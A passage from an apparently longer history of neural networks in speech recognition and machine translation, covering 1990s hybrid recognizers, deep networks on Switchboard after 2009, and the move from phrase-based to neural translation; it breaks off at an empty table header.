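That is a useful gain from far fewer states than Gaussian systems had. Thousands more states might not have helped, since Robinson and colleagues found that their networks worked best with fewer states than a traditional HMM.

One of the hybrids' advantages was discriminative training. Their networks learned to raise the probability of the right phone at the expense of the others, whereas standard training for Gaussian mixtures ignores the competing states. This advantage shrank once laboratories could train large Gaussian systems discriminatively too.

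### Why they were cheaper to develop

Training a Gaussian mixture is easy to divide among computers. To update the centre of a bell curve, a program averages the sound vectors of the frames assigned to that curve. Suppose one computer finds 300 such frames, whose first numbers add up to 600, and another finds 100, whose first numbers add up to 400. The first number of the new centre is (600 + 400)/(300 + 100) = 2.5, the same as if one computer had processed all 400 frames. A hundred computers can therefore each process a hundredth of the recordings and exchange only their sums and frame counts after each pass.

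The hybrid groups trained their networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each frame or small group of frames. Each adjustment depends on the previous one, so the work is much harder to divide among processors. Even with special-purpose hardware, ICSI's largest network took 21 days to train. The recurrent networks ran on an array of 28 signal-processing chips, whose memory limited the feedback to 256 numbers.

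The computation needed for training also limited the number of states. The 8,000-unit network had 252 inputs and 54 outputs, so it needed (252 + 54) × 8,000 = 2.4 million weights. Replacing the 54 phones with 5,000 context-dependent states would have raised that to 42 million. If training time had grown in proportion, 21 days would have become about a year. Factorization was a way to avoid this extra computation. The hybrids had too few states partly because of the computation required, and this shortage made them less accurate.

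Once trained, hybrids took little computation to run. The search could immediately drop any phone to which the network gave a very low probability, which typically eliminated over 60% of the search with little or no extra error. A reduced version of the 1998 system transcribed news in real time on an ordinary PC, with about 25% more errors. But each large network took three weeks to train, so a laboratory could test few ideas in a year, and fast recognition didn't make up for that in a competition judged on error rates.

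Shared software helped keep the field on Gaussian mixtures. Cambridge's Gaussian team built its recognizers with the HMM Toolkit (HTK), which it also distributed to other laboratories. According to Makhoul, Cambridge was still improving the toolkit during GALE, releasing a version with better documentation for discriminative training. A newcomer could start from a well-tested Gaussian recognizer and add one idea to it. Someone trying a large hybrid needed unusual hardware and software, and also had to rebuild the adaptation methods that Gaussian users already had.

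### Larger networks and more speech

The hybrid groups shared the suspicion that their simple phone models could not make much use of large collections of speech. In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) tested this on broadcast news by varying the size of the network and the amount of training speech together.

They trained a network for every combination of four sizes (500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hidden units) and four amounts of speech (9.25, 18.5, 37 and 74 hours). From the smallest combination to the largest, both the network and the data grew eightfold, so each pass through the data took about 64 times as much computation. Robinson and colleagues plot the sixteen error rates on a scale from 44% down to 32%. Increasing both together lowered the error rate over the whole range. Ellis's September slides give error rates for two points in this range, about 40% with 200,000 parameters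 and 4 million frames, and 33% with 800,000 parameters and 16 million frames.

The group then kept going with a different set of sound features. These are the results from Ellis's December slides, where "combined" means merged with ABBOT's recurrent networks:

| Hidden units | Training speech | Training time | WER alone | WER combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 hours | 4 days | 39.4% | 29.9% |
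| 2,000, with new frame labels | 37 hours | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 hours | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 hours | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

The last two steps removed 9% and 10% of the network's errors, so performance had not levelled off. Ellis and Morgan nevertheless reported diminishing returns for the largest systems. The table is compatible with that, because some of the 8,000-unit network's gain came from better frame labels. The test also used only about half an hour of speech, so differences of a point or less mean little.

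Ellis and Morgan found that, for a fixed training time, about 25 training frames per parameter worked best. Their largest network had 2.5 million parameters and trained on 32 million frames, or only about 13 per parameter. By their rule, a network with 1.8 million parameters and about 200 hours of speech would have been a better use of the same three weeks, but the official collection contained only 142 hours. Doubling both the network and the data again would have required more transcribed recordings and, at the same speed, about 12 weeks of training.

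The neural network hybrids had not reached a limit in 1998, at least up to 142 hours, but each further gain required several times as much computing, and they were still well behind Gaussian mixtures.

### Networks inside Gaussian recognizers

Some laboratories found a compromise that kept the Gaussian system intact. In the Tandem method, a network estimates phone probabilities for each frame. The system takes their logarithms, transforms them to make them less correlated, and adds them to the acoustic feature vector, instead of using the probabilities directly as HMM scores. Gaussian mixtures then model the longer vector in the usual way, so adaptation, context-dependent states and discriminative training still work.

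Bottleneck features are a variant in which the network has one deliberately narrow hidden layer, which forces it to compress the information that identifies the phone into a few numbers. After training, the recognizer uses the values in that layer instead of the network's final output. Cambridge typically added 26 such numbers to each sound vector in its GALE recognizers. The network didn't need to use the same units as the recognizer. Cambridge found that a network trained on Arabic phones produced very useful features for a recognizer that worked from Arabic letters.

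By the mid-2000s, leading Gaussian mixture systems had adopted features computed by neural networks. *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW* (Stolcke, Chen and colleagues, 2006) lists these features among the components of the recognizer it describes.

But much of the benefit disappeared in a full system. Makhoul reports that Cambridge saw large reductions in errors when it trained the Gaussian mixtures in the standard way. After the team added discriminative training, adaptation and system combination, the gains were "much reduced but still worthwhile". LIMSI, which trained its Arabic networks on 1,200 hours of transcribed speech, measured a gain of about 5% over a complete system without them.

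A likely explanation is that the techniques corrected some of the same errors. A network learns to separate similar phones, as discriminative training does, and to ignore differences between voices, which speaker adaptation removes. LIMSI's comparison of network inputs fits this account. Inputs that followed each frequency band over time added more to the usual sound features than nine frames of those same features did.

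Tandem was a sensible way to benefit from neural networks without giving up a decade of engineering work on Gaussian mixtures. It also meant that researchers judged networks by how much they improved systems that were already highly tuned. A 5% gain gave them little reason to expect that replacing the mixtures with a network would later cut errors much more.

### The case for higher error rates

In the abstract of a talk titled *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, Bourlard (1995) argued that the field's way of judging ideas was an obstacle to progress. In his view, years of tuning had brought the leading systems to a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a better system exists elsewhere. Almost any sufficiently new approach would at first raise the error rate, so a field that pursued only immediate reductions would suppress innovation. Bourlard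 promised examples in which a higher error rate had eventually led to a better recognizer, including one in which the error rate rose to 130%.

Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) developed the argument in a paper with the same title, and Flanagan (1996) published comments on it in the same issue. Hermansky and Morgan (2003) later restated it in *Show What You Know* as error = $F(P)$, where $P$ stands for all the choices that define a system. If $F$ had a single valley, gradual improvement would reach the bottom. Since it almost certainly has many, reaching the lowest one may require letting the error rise for a while.

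This could mislead a funder. Suppose ten years of tuning halved an old method's WER from 40% to 20%, and a new method starts at 30%. The new method looks like a failure because it makes 50% more errors than the old one does now. If tuning also halved its WER, it would reach 15%, but nobody knows in advance whether tuning will help it as much.

Hermansky and Morgan also blamed publication habits. As reviewers and editors, they had rarely seen a paper report a failure without an offsetting success, and they suspected researchers were censoring themselves. They wanted people to report where a technique stopped working, so that others could tell when the field was near a local minimum.

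The hybrid groups had some evidence from their own work that judging a component by itself can be misleading. Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, describe a recognizer for broadcast news that used a new kind of sound feature, the modulation spectrogram, which emphasizes changes in the sound over steady tones. Robinson and colleagues compared three kinds of features for a second network to work alongside ABBOT's recurrent networks, which had a WER of 33.2% by themselves:

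| Features for the second network | WER alone | WER with the recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual linear prediction, the kind ABBOT used | 36.7% | 31.1% |
| RASTA, a filtered version of those | 44.4% | 32.5% |
| Modulation spectrogram | 39.4% | 29.9% |

The modulation spectrogram performed worse than the familiar features on its own, but combining them improved recognition immediately because the two led to different errors. Researchers therefore didn't have to accept a worse recognizer for years before seeing a benefit.

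Later history supports part of the argument. A better approach did exist, since hybrids overtook Gaussian systems after researchers returned to them with deeper networks. The hybrids of 1998 also trailed for roughly the reason Bourlard gave. Much of their deficit came from the lack of adaptation, one of the refinements Gaussian systems had accumulated, rather than from a flaw in the basic idea.

But the Gaussian systems of 1996 still had a lot of room to improve. Their best error rate on telephone conversations fell from 43% in 1995 to 15.2% in 2004, far more than changes in the tests could explain. A funder who had moved all the money to hybrids in 1996 would have risked most of that progress for a method that took another 15 years to outperform Gaussian systems on telephone speech. The argument fits the years after 2004 much better, when gains from the usual refinements had become hard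 to find.

Research on neural networks could continue without the whole field accepting higher error rates. A few groups accepted them and published competitive but inferior results for years, partly with money from ESPRIT, a European research program that supported both ABBOT and the joint system of 1998. But persistence alone was not enough for their systems to overtake Gaussian mixtures in five years of official tests.

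The argument also gives no way to choose among methods that currently do worse. Whole-phone models, for example, lagged behind ordinary HMMs and never caught up. Ellis and Morgan's experiment was more informative than a bad score alone, because it showed that a simple network improved steadily with more speech and computing.

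## How did neural networks cut speech recognition errors after 2009?

The recognizers that overtook Gaussian mixtures were hybrids, like those that Gaussian mixtures had outperformed in the 1990s. The newer networks had more hidden layers and, on large tasks, hundreds or thousands of outputs instead of a few dozen. In 2011, one such hybrid made about a third fewer errors on telephone calls than a Gaussian system trained on the same recordings, although the best Gaussian system of 2004 was probably still more accurate. By 2017, neural recognizers had error rates roughly half those of 2004.

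### A small gain on phones

Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton's 2009 paper *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* tested deep networks on TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud. Recognizers tested on TIMIT identify phones (individual speech sounds) instead of words, which keeps experiments quick.

The network takes in 11 frames of sound, the current one and five on either side. Each frame has 39 numbers, which makes 429 inputs. These feed a hidden layer of, typically, 2,048 units, which feeds another, and so on for up to eight layers. Each layer multiplies the values from the layer below, $v$, by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a constant $a$ for each unit, and squeezes the results into the range from 0 to 1:

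$$v_{\text{next}} = \sigma(Wv + a), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The output layer converts its totals, $z_s$, into probabilities for 183 HMM states, three for each of TIMIT's 61 phone labels:

$$p(s|x) = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{s'} e^{z_{s'}}}$$

The Viterbi algorithm then finds the best sequence of phones, as in other HMM recognizers.

Networks this deep were hard to train. The usual method, backpropagation, starts from the errors at the output and works backwards to find how each weight should change. Over many layers, the corrections can become far too large or too small. Mohamed and colleagues therefore began with pretraining, which sets the weights one layer at a time without using any labels. For each example, the program works out which hidden units switch on, reconstructs the input from them, and works out the hidden units again from the reconstruction. It then changes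 the weight between input $i$ and hidden unit $j$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\left(\langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}\right)$$

The angle brackets denote averages over the examples. Suppose an input and a hidden unit are both on in 60% of the examples but only 40% of the reconstructions. With a step size $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.02, which makes them more likely to be on together in later reconstructions. Once a layer is trained, its hidden values become the data for the next one. After the last layer is trained, backpropagation adjusts the whole network using the phone labels.

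The best network got 23.0% of phones wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method, a relative reduction of 6%. That was weak evidence for a breakthrough, because the test has only 192 sentences. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by four research groups, reports that a Gaussian system with techniques from large-vocabulary recognition also made a similar gain at about the same time. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes the network as only slightly better than the leading single system of the time. But Microsoft's researchers found that the two systems made very different errors, which encouraged them to pursue the new approach.

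### Voice search and context-dependent outputs

Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011), in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, moved from recognizing phones (individual speech sounds) to recognizing words. They used recordings from Bing's mobile voice search, in which people asked for businesses and places, often with noise or music in the background. The requests averaged about two words, so the researchers measured the share that the recognizer got entirely right.

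Their main change was to the outputs. Instead of the states of single phones, the network predicted the 761 context-dependent states of an existing Gaussian recognizer. The rest of that recognizer could stay almost as it was. These are the results on the development set after training on 24 hours of speech:

| Acoustic model | Requests fully correct |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, standard training | 62.9% |
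| Gaussian mixtures, best discriminative training | 65.5% |
| Network with single-phone outputs, 1 hidden layer | 59.3% |
| Network with single-phone outputs, 3 hidden layers | 64.2% |
| Context-dependent outputs, 1 hidden layer, no pretraining | 68.0% |
| Context-dependent outputs, 1 hidden layer, pretraining | 68.1% |
| Context-dependent outputs, 2 hidden layers, no pretraining | 68.2% |
| Context-dependent outputs, 2 hidden layers, pretraining | 69.5% |
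| Context-dependent outputs, 5 hidden layers, pretraining | 70.3% |
| The same, with better frame labels and retuned transitions | 71.8% |

The network with one hidden layer and single-phone outputs resembles a basic hybrid of the 1990s and performs worse than Gaussian mixtures. Context-dependent outputs add nearly nine points, enough for a single-layer network without pretraining to outperform the best Gaussian system. Going from one layer to five adds another 2.2 points. A network with a single layer of about 16,000 units reached only 68.6%, although it had slightly more weights than the five-layer network.

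On the separate test set, the final network got 69.6% of requests right and the best Gaussian system got 63.8%, so the share with errors fell from 36.2% to 30.4%, a relative drop of 16%. Increasing the training speech from 24 to 2,100 hours had helped the Gaussian approach much less, raising accuracy from 60.4% to 62.9% with standard training. This comparison slightly understates the value of more data, because most of the extra transcripts came from users' implicit confirmations and about one in ten of those was wrong.

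### What mattered on Switchboard?

Switchboard was a harder test of the method, and the results reached a much larger audience because other laboratories could use the same recordings. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported a WER of 18.5% on the Fisher calls from RT-03, compared with 27.4% for a Gaussian system with discriminative training. Later accounts usually cite this reduction of about a third.

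The network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and 9,304 outputs. With 429 inputs, it had

$$429 \times 2{,}048 + 6 \times 2{,}048^2 + 2{,}048 \times 9{,}304 \approx 45.1 \text{ million}$$

weights, of which the output layer accounts for 19.1 million. The largest hybrid network in the 1998 broadcast-news evaluation had about 2.5 million.

Seide, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, show how the error rate changed as they built up the network. All the systems here learned from the same 309 hours of Switchboard calls:

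| Acoustic model | Hub5'00, Switchboard half | RT-03, Fisher calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with 1 hidden layer, one frame at a time | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| With five neighboring frames on each side | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| With 7 hidden layers and the same number of weights | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| With frame labels from the network itself | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| With about two-thirds of the weights set to zero | 16.1% | 18.5% |

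Depth made the most difference, removing 24% of the errors on both tests, while neighboring frames removed 13–14%. Widening the network did not replace adding layers, since a single layer of about 16,000 units still had a WER of 22.1% on Hub5'00. Hinton and colleagues attribute most of the networks' gains to neighboring frames and context-dependent states, but on Switchboard that understates the effect of depth. On voice search, where the networks trained on only 24 hours of speech, the choice of outputs clearly mattered more.

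Pretraining, which had started the revival, turned out to be almost unnecessary. Starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones raised WER by almost two points with two or three hidden layers, but the difference was only 0.3 points with seven. A simpler method, which added one layer at a time and trained briefly on the labels after each addition, gave a WER 0.3 points lower than the original pretraining. By 2013, Deng and colleagues had concluded that pretraining was unnecessary with a very large amount of labelled speech. Random weights worked well if they were neither too large nor too small. Pretraining remained useful when labelled speech was scarce.

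### How large was the gain over the best Gaussian systems?

The 27.4% baseline was a reasonable system, but it transcribed each call in a single pass without adapting to the speaker, unlike the leading Gaussian recognizers. Seide and colleagues also tested stronger Gaussian systems, including one that used about 2,000 hours of Fisher calls and merged several outputs:

| Gaussian system | Network | Test | WER, Gaussian | WER, network | Relative reduction |
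|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 309 hours, one pass | 309 hours, one pass | RT-03 Fisher | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| 309 hours, adapted | 309 hours, adapted | Hub5'00 Switchboard | 20.4% | 16.4% | 20% |
| 309 hours, adapted | 309 hours, adapted and refined | Hub5'00 Switchboard | 20.4% | 15.5% | 24% |
| 2,000 hours, adapted, multi-pass | 309 hours, one pass | RT-03 Fisher | 18.6% | 18.5% | 1% |
| 2,000 hours, adapted, multi-pass | 309 hours, one pass | Hub5'00 Switchboard | 17.1% | 16.1% | 6% |
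| 2,000 hours, adapted, multi-pass | 309 hours, adapted and refined | RT-03 Fisher | 18.6% | 16.9% | 9% |

When both systems had the same training speech and adaptation, the network removed 20–24% of errors instead of a third. The "refined" network had the new frame labels and the zeroed weights. The paper's conclusion reports a reduction of more than 30% over Gaussian systems with vocal-tract normalization, one of the main forms of adaptation, but in its results on Hub5'00 the error rate fell from 21.5% to 16.1%, a reduction of 25%.

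The gap narrowed because deep networks had already learned part of what adaptation does. Vocal-tract normalization stretches or compresses the frequency scale to compensate for the length of a speaker's vocal tract. Seide and colleagues unexpectedly found that it removed 9% of the Gaussian system's errors, 7% of those from a network with one hidden layer, and only 2% of those from a network with seven.

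IBM's 2004 system was a stronger Gaussian recognizer than even the 2,000-hour system. Its WER was 16.1% on the whole RT-03 test, slightly better than the adapted network's 16.9% on the Fisher calls alone, which were the easier half. If the two halves differed as much for IBM's system as they did for BBN's, IBM's WER on the Fisher calls was about 13%, and the network made roughly a quarter more errors. The 2011 network therefore probably did not set a record for conversational English, but it was impressive because it came so close with about a seventh of the training speech and a far simpler system.

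Gains on other tasks varied just as widely. Hinton and colleagues compare networks with Gaussian systems on five large-vocabulary tasks, and the table adds whether the Gaussian system adapted to the speaker:

| Task | Network's training speech | Error rate, Gaussian | Error rate, network | Relative reduction | Gaussian adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (RT-03 Fisher) | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% | No |
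| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% | No |
| Bing voice search (requests) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% | No |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% | Yes |
| English broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% | Yes |

The two smallest gains came against the two adapted baselines, although the networks in those tests also received speaker-adapted input. Adaptation can't be the whole explanation, since networks still removed at least 20% of errors on Switchboard when both systems used it. Google's result is stronger than it looks, because its Gaussian system was trained on much more speech than the network.

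IBM also used a deep network only to supply features for Gaussian mixtures, much like the earlier Tandem systems. On broadcast news with 50 hours of training speech, this approach matched the hybrid's 17.5% WER. With 430 hours, it lowered WER from 16.0% to 15.5%, a relative reduction of only 3%. In 2012, a laboratory with a highly tuned Gaussian recognizer could still reasonably have kept it.

### What brought the error rate down to 5.5%?

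WER on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00 fell by almost two-thirds in about six years after 2011. Saon and colleagues report IBM's results for 2014 and 2015 and also cover 2017, while *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* covers both 2016 systems. The last row shows the record system that Faria and colleagues rescored.

| System | Switchboard half | CallHome half |
|---|---|---|
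| Microsoft, 2011, adapted network | 15.5% | – |
| IBM, 2014 | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| IBM, 2015 | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| IBM, 2016 | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| Microsoft, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM, later record | 4.3% | – |

No single invention accounts for the fall in error rates. The first two systems were trained only on Switchboard calls, and the next four on about 2,000 hours of speech.

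Part of the reduction came from networks better suited to sound. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture of the sound, with time on one axis and frequency on the other. It uses the same filter at different frequencies, so it can recognize a pattern even when the length of a speaker's vocal tract shifts it up or down. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep from earlier frames, and the versions in these systems processed the speech both forward and backward.

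Microsoft compared these designs in early versions of its 2016 system, with the same speaker information and discriminative training for each. An ordinary deep network had a WER of 10.2% on the Switchboard half, an LSTM 8.9%, and two convolutional designs 8.6% and 8.5%. The newer networks made 13–17% fewer errors than the ordinary one.

Discriminative training over whole utterances, an idea from the Gaussian era, also continued to reduce errors. In IBM's 2015 system it lowered the ordinary deep network's WER from 11.7% to 10.3%, a 12% relative reduction. If Wegmann and colleagues were right that such training compensates for the HMM's independence assumption, it should still have helped, because all these recognizers used HMM states. Increasing the number of outputs mattered much less by then. Going from 16,000 to 32,000 states lowered WER by 0.3 points, and going to 64,000 lost most of that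 gain.

Language models contributed at least as much as the new acoustic networks. Unlike an n-gram model, a neural language model represents words as lists of numbers, so what it learns about one word can carry over to similar ones, and a recurrent version can use everything said earlier in the utterance. Microsoft added neural models that predicted words forwards and others that predicted them backwards:

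| Language model, with the same convolutional acoustic network | WER, Switchboard half |
|---|---|
| Four-word n-gram model | 8.6% |
| With a basic recurrent network | 7.6% |
| With larger recurrent networks, web text and both directions | 6.9% |
| With LSTMs in both directions instead | 6.6% |

The neural models removed 23% of the errors by re-ranking up to 500 candidate transcripts per utterance. Always choosing the best candidate would have given a word error rate (WER) of 2.7%, so the recognizer had usually found a better transcript than the one it ranked first. IBM's gains from language modelling were somewhat smaller. In 2015, adding two kinds of model lowered its WER from 8.8% to 8.0%, and in 2017 a larger set lowered it from 6.7% to 5.5%.

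The last step was system combination, as in 2000. Microsoft's best single acoustic network had a WER of 6.6%, and combining it with others lowered the rate to 5.8%. Combining four LSTMs that differed only in details such as the pronunciation dictionary had already lowered it to 6.0%.

### The 2004 tests again

IBM's researchers worried that the field had tuned its systems too closely to Hub5'00, so in 2017 they also ran their recognizer on the official tests from 2002 to 2004, which laboratories had rarely used in a decade. Those results are the best measure of progress since the Gaussian era. On RT-04, WER was 8.0%, compared with 15.2% for IBM's winning system in 2004. On RT-03, it was 8.3%, compared with 16.1%. Both are reductions of just under half.

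Yet the amount of transcribed speech available to IBM had barely changed, from about 2,100 hours in 2004 to 1,975 hours in 2017. At the rate its Gaussian system had improved with data, halving the errors would have taken about 6 million hours. The 2017 system also had much more computing power and new text for its language models, so the acoustic networks don't account for all of the improvement.

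Microsoft trained one of its 2016 networks on only about 300 hours of speech, as Seide and colleagues had done, and the network's WER on the Switchboard half was 7.7%. This was about half the 15.5% of the adapted 2011 network, though better language models again contributed to the drop.

Neural networks cut errors by nearly half in recognizers that still used the HMM, although Wegmann and Gillick suspected that recognizers could hardly improve while they kept the HMM's independence assumption.

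### Where errors remained high

The lowest figures come from favorable conditions. IBM's researchers thought the average across their six test sets, about 8%, was more realistic than the 5.5% on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00. On CallHome, where friends and relatives talk more casually, the word error rate was 10.3%. Almost all of IBM's 1,975 hours of training speech came from calls between strangers, and only 15 hours came from CallHome.

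When Microsoft increased the training speech for one network from about 300 to 2,000 hours, the word error rate fell by 14% on Switchboard, from 7.7% to 6.6%, and by 26% on CallHome, from 17.0% to 12.5%. The harder CallHome calls improved more, even though little of the added speech resembled them. The larger collection probably exposed the network to a wider range of voices and telephones.

Some early deep systems were particularly weak at handling noise. Hinton and colleagues describe a Tandem recognizer in which pretraining cut errors by more than a third on fairly clean recordings but had almost no effect in very heavy noise. Later systems such as Whisper handled noise much better.

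## How did neural networks change machine translation?

Neural networks first replaced one part of the statistical systems used in machine translation, much as they had in speech recognition. Speech researchers kept using HMMs for years, but translation researchers soon replaced the whole system with a single network. By 2016, this approach outperformed phrase-based translation for most languages with plenty of data.

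### A network inside a statistical translator

Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014), in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, added a network to the BBN translator that had won the Arabic part of NIST's 2012 evaluation. Unlike an ordinary language model, this network also used the foreign sentence. Its input was the previous three English words and 11 foreign words, centred on the one that corresponds to the English word it had to predict:

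$$P(T|S) \approx \prod_i p(t_i \mid t_{i-1}, t_{i-2}, t_{i-3}, S_i)$$

Here $S_i$ is the window of 11 foreign words. Nobody could estimate these probabilities by counting, because almost no combination of 15 words occurs twice. Like neural language models, the network avoids this problem by turning each word into a list of numbers, 192 in this case.

The window was wide enough to help with many split verbs, but not all. In "Er schlägt dem Ausschuss einen neuen Termin vor", it would be centred on "schlägt" and reach five words to the right, as far as "Termin", one word short of the "vor" that changes the verb's meaning. Without "neuen", both parts of the verb would fit.

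Speed had been the main obstacle to using such networks during the search for a translation. BBN's Arabic system needed about 1,200 network calculations for every source word, which took 10.9 seconds with a plain version of the network. Devlin and colleagues trained the network so that its output scores could serve as approximate probabilities without summing over all 32,000 English words. They also calculated each word's contribution to the first hidden layer in advance and stored it. These changes cut the time to 0.0008 seconds per source word but lowered the BLEU score by about 0.3 points.

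| System, NIST 2012 test | Arabic–English BLEU | Chinese–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Best official entry in 2012 | 49.5 | 32.6 |
| BBN's full system | 49.8 | 33.4 |
| The same with the new networks | 52.8 | 34.7 |
| Simple system with five kinds of feature | 43.4 | 30.1 |
| The same with the new networks | 49.7 | 32.2 |

BBN's Arabic score had been rising by about 1.9 points a year, so the three-point gain equaled about a year and a half of ordinary progress. More strikingly, the last row shows that a basic translator with the networks matched BBN's winning entry, which contained years of linguistic engineering. The gain in Chinese was less than half the gain in Arabic, as with most of BBN's earlier improvements.

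Most of the benefit came from using the foreign words. In a separate test on Arabic web forums, a network that used only the previous English words produced just a third of the gain. Using the network to choose among 1,000 finished translations added 0.3 points to a system that already had a neural language model, while using it to guide the search for a translation added 1.6.

Others got mixed results from the idea. *Statistical Machine Translation Features with Multitask Tensor Networks* (2015) reports gains of 2.7 points in Arabic and 1.9 in Chinese over Devlin and colleagues' results, partly from networks that modelled reordering. But *Egyptian Arabic to English Statistical Machine Translation System for NIST OpenMT'2015* (2016) reports gains of between 0.04 and 0.57 points with the open-source Moses version. The system's developers suspected that their small training set and the informal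 text limited the gains.

### One network for the whole sentence

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, did away with the phrase table, the reordering model and the separate language model. One recurrent network, the encoder, reads the source sentence word by word and ends with a list of numbers that represents all of it. A second network, the decoder, starts from that list and produces the translation one word at a time, until it produces a marker for the end of the sentence. Training adjusts both networks together to raise the probability of the human translation:

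$$p(e|f) = \prod_i p(e_i \mid e_1, \dots, e_{i-1}, f)$$

Unlike an n-gram model, which uses only the last few words, a neural translation model predicts each word from the entire source sentence and all the words it has already written. During training, an error at the end of the translation can also change how the encoder represents the first source word, which tuning a phrase-based system could not do.

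On the 2014 WMT test for English–French, five of these translators working together scored 34.8 BLEU, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based baseline and 37.0 for the year's best system. Reversing the word order of the source sentence raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6, apparently because it brought the first source words closer to the first words of the translation. This gain pointed to a weakness in the encoder, which had to compress every sentence, whatever its length, into 8,000 numbers, and how much it retained depended on word order.

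Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) removed this bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their encoder keeps a separate vector $h_j$ for each source word, built by reading the sentence in both directions. Before writing word $i$, the decoder compares its current state $s_{i-1}$ with each of these vectors, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average:

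$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The function $a$ is a small network trained together with the rest of the model. This mechanism, called attention, does not require word alignments to be supplied.

Attention lets the decoder use both halves of the German verb at once. Suppose the decoder has written "he" and needs a verb, and that "schlägt" and "vor" each get a score of 3 while the other six words get 0. Since $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^0 = 1$, the exponentials add up to 2 × 20.1 + 6 = 46.2. Each half of the verb gets a weight of 20.1/46.2 = 0.435, and every other word gets 1/46.2 = 0.022.

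If the vectors are simplified to two numbers, with (1, 0) for "schlägt", (0, 1) for "vor" and (0, 0) for the rest, the average is (0.435, 0.435). For "Er schlägt den Ausschuss" ("He beats the committee"), which has no "vor", the same scores give (0.87, 0). The decoder receives clearly different inputs and can learn to write "proposes" for one and "beats" for the other. Adding "für die nächste Sitzung" to the first sentence puts four more words between the halves of the verb, but their weights fall only from 0.435 to 0.40 because distance itself carries no penalty.

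In Bahdanau and colleagues' English–French test, attention raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8, still below Moses's 33.3. Much of the remaining gap came from the network's vocabulary, which was limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, a version of the network trained for longer scored 36.2, compared with 35.6 for Moses.

### How quickly did statistical translation lose?

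At WMT in 2015, judges ranked a neural English–German system from Montreal joint first with Edinburgh's syntax-based system. A year later, Edinburgh entered neural systems in eight translation directions, and in seven directions they were the best or joint best among systems with restricted training data.

Edinburgh's networks had two additions that made up for earlier weaknesses. They split rare words into pieces, so that hardly any words were outside the vocabulary. They also learned from text that existed only in the target language, the kind used to train the giant language models of the 2000s. A second translation system translated that text back into the source language, producing artificial sentence pairs in which genuine target sentences were matched with flawed source sentences.

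Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang (2016) ran a much broader comparison in *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* They trained both kinds of system on about 11 million sentence pairs from United Nations documents in six languages. The neural system did as well or better in 28 of the 30 translation directions, and trailed slightly in French–Spanish and Russian–English. It often won by seven to nine BLEU points when translating to or from Chinese, a language the teams in DARPA's GALE program had struggled with for years, gaining two or three points. However, the test documents came from the same source as the training data, a condition later found to suit neural systems best.

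*Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016) looked more closely at English–German, the pair that had come closest to a real stall. Professional translators corrected the output of one neural and three phrase-based systems on transcribed TED talks. The neural output needed 26% less editing than the best of the others. It had about half as many word-order errors and about 70% fewer misplaced verbs, but only 17% fewer wrong word choices. This is what one would expect if the old models had trouble with German largely because they considered only a short stretch of the sentence at a time. The neural system's lead shrank on long sentences.

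Google switched its public service to neural translation in 2016. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) had people rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the average was 4.885 for the phrase-based system, 5.428 for the neural system and 5.504 for human translators. For Chinese to English, the averages were 3.694, 4.263 and 4.636. Across six translation directions, the neural system closed between 59% and 88% of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators. Raters saw simple sentences in isolation, so the remaining gap was probably larger on real documents.

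Neural translation did not at first outperform statistical systems in Arabic, where those systems had improved fastest. *First Result on Arabic Neural Machine Translation* (2016) reports that the neural system only matched a phrase-based one.

### Where the curves cross

Koehn and Knowles (2017) collected the bad news in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. Their best-known experiment trained English–Spanish systems on ever larger shares of the same text. (The phrase-based scores are the ones that showed shrinking returns to data earlier.)

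| Words of translated text | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with large language model | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
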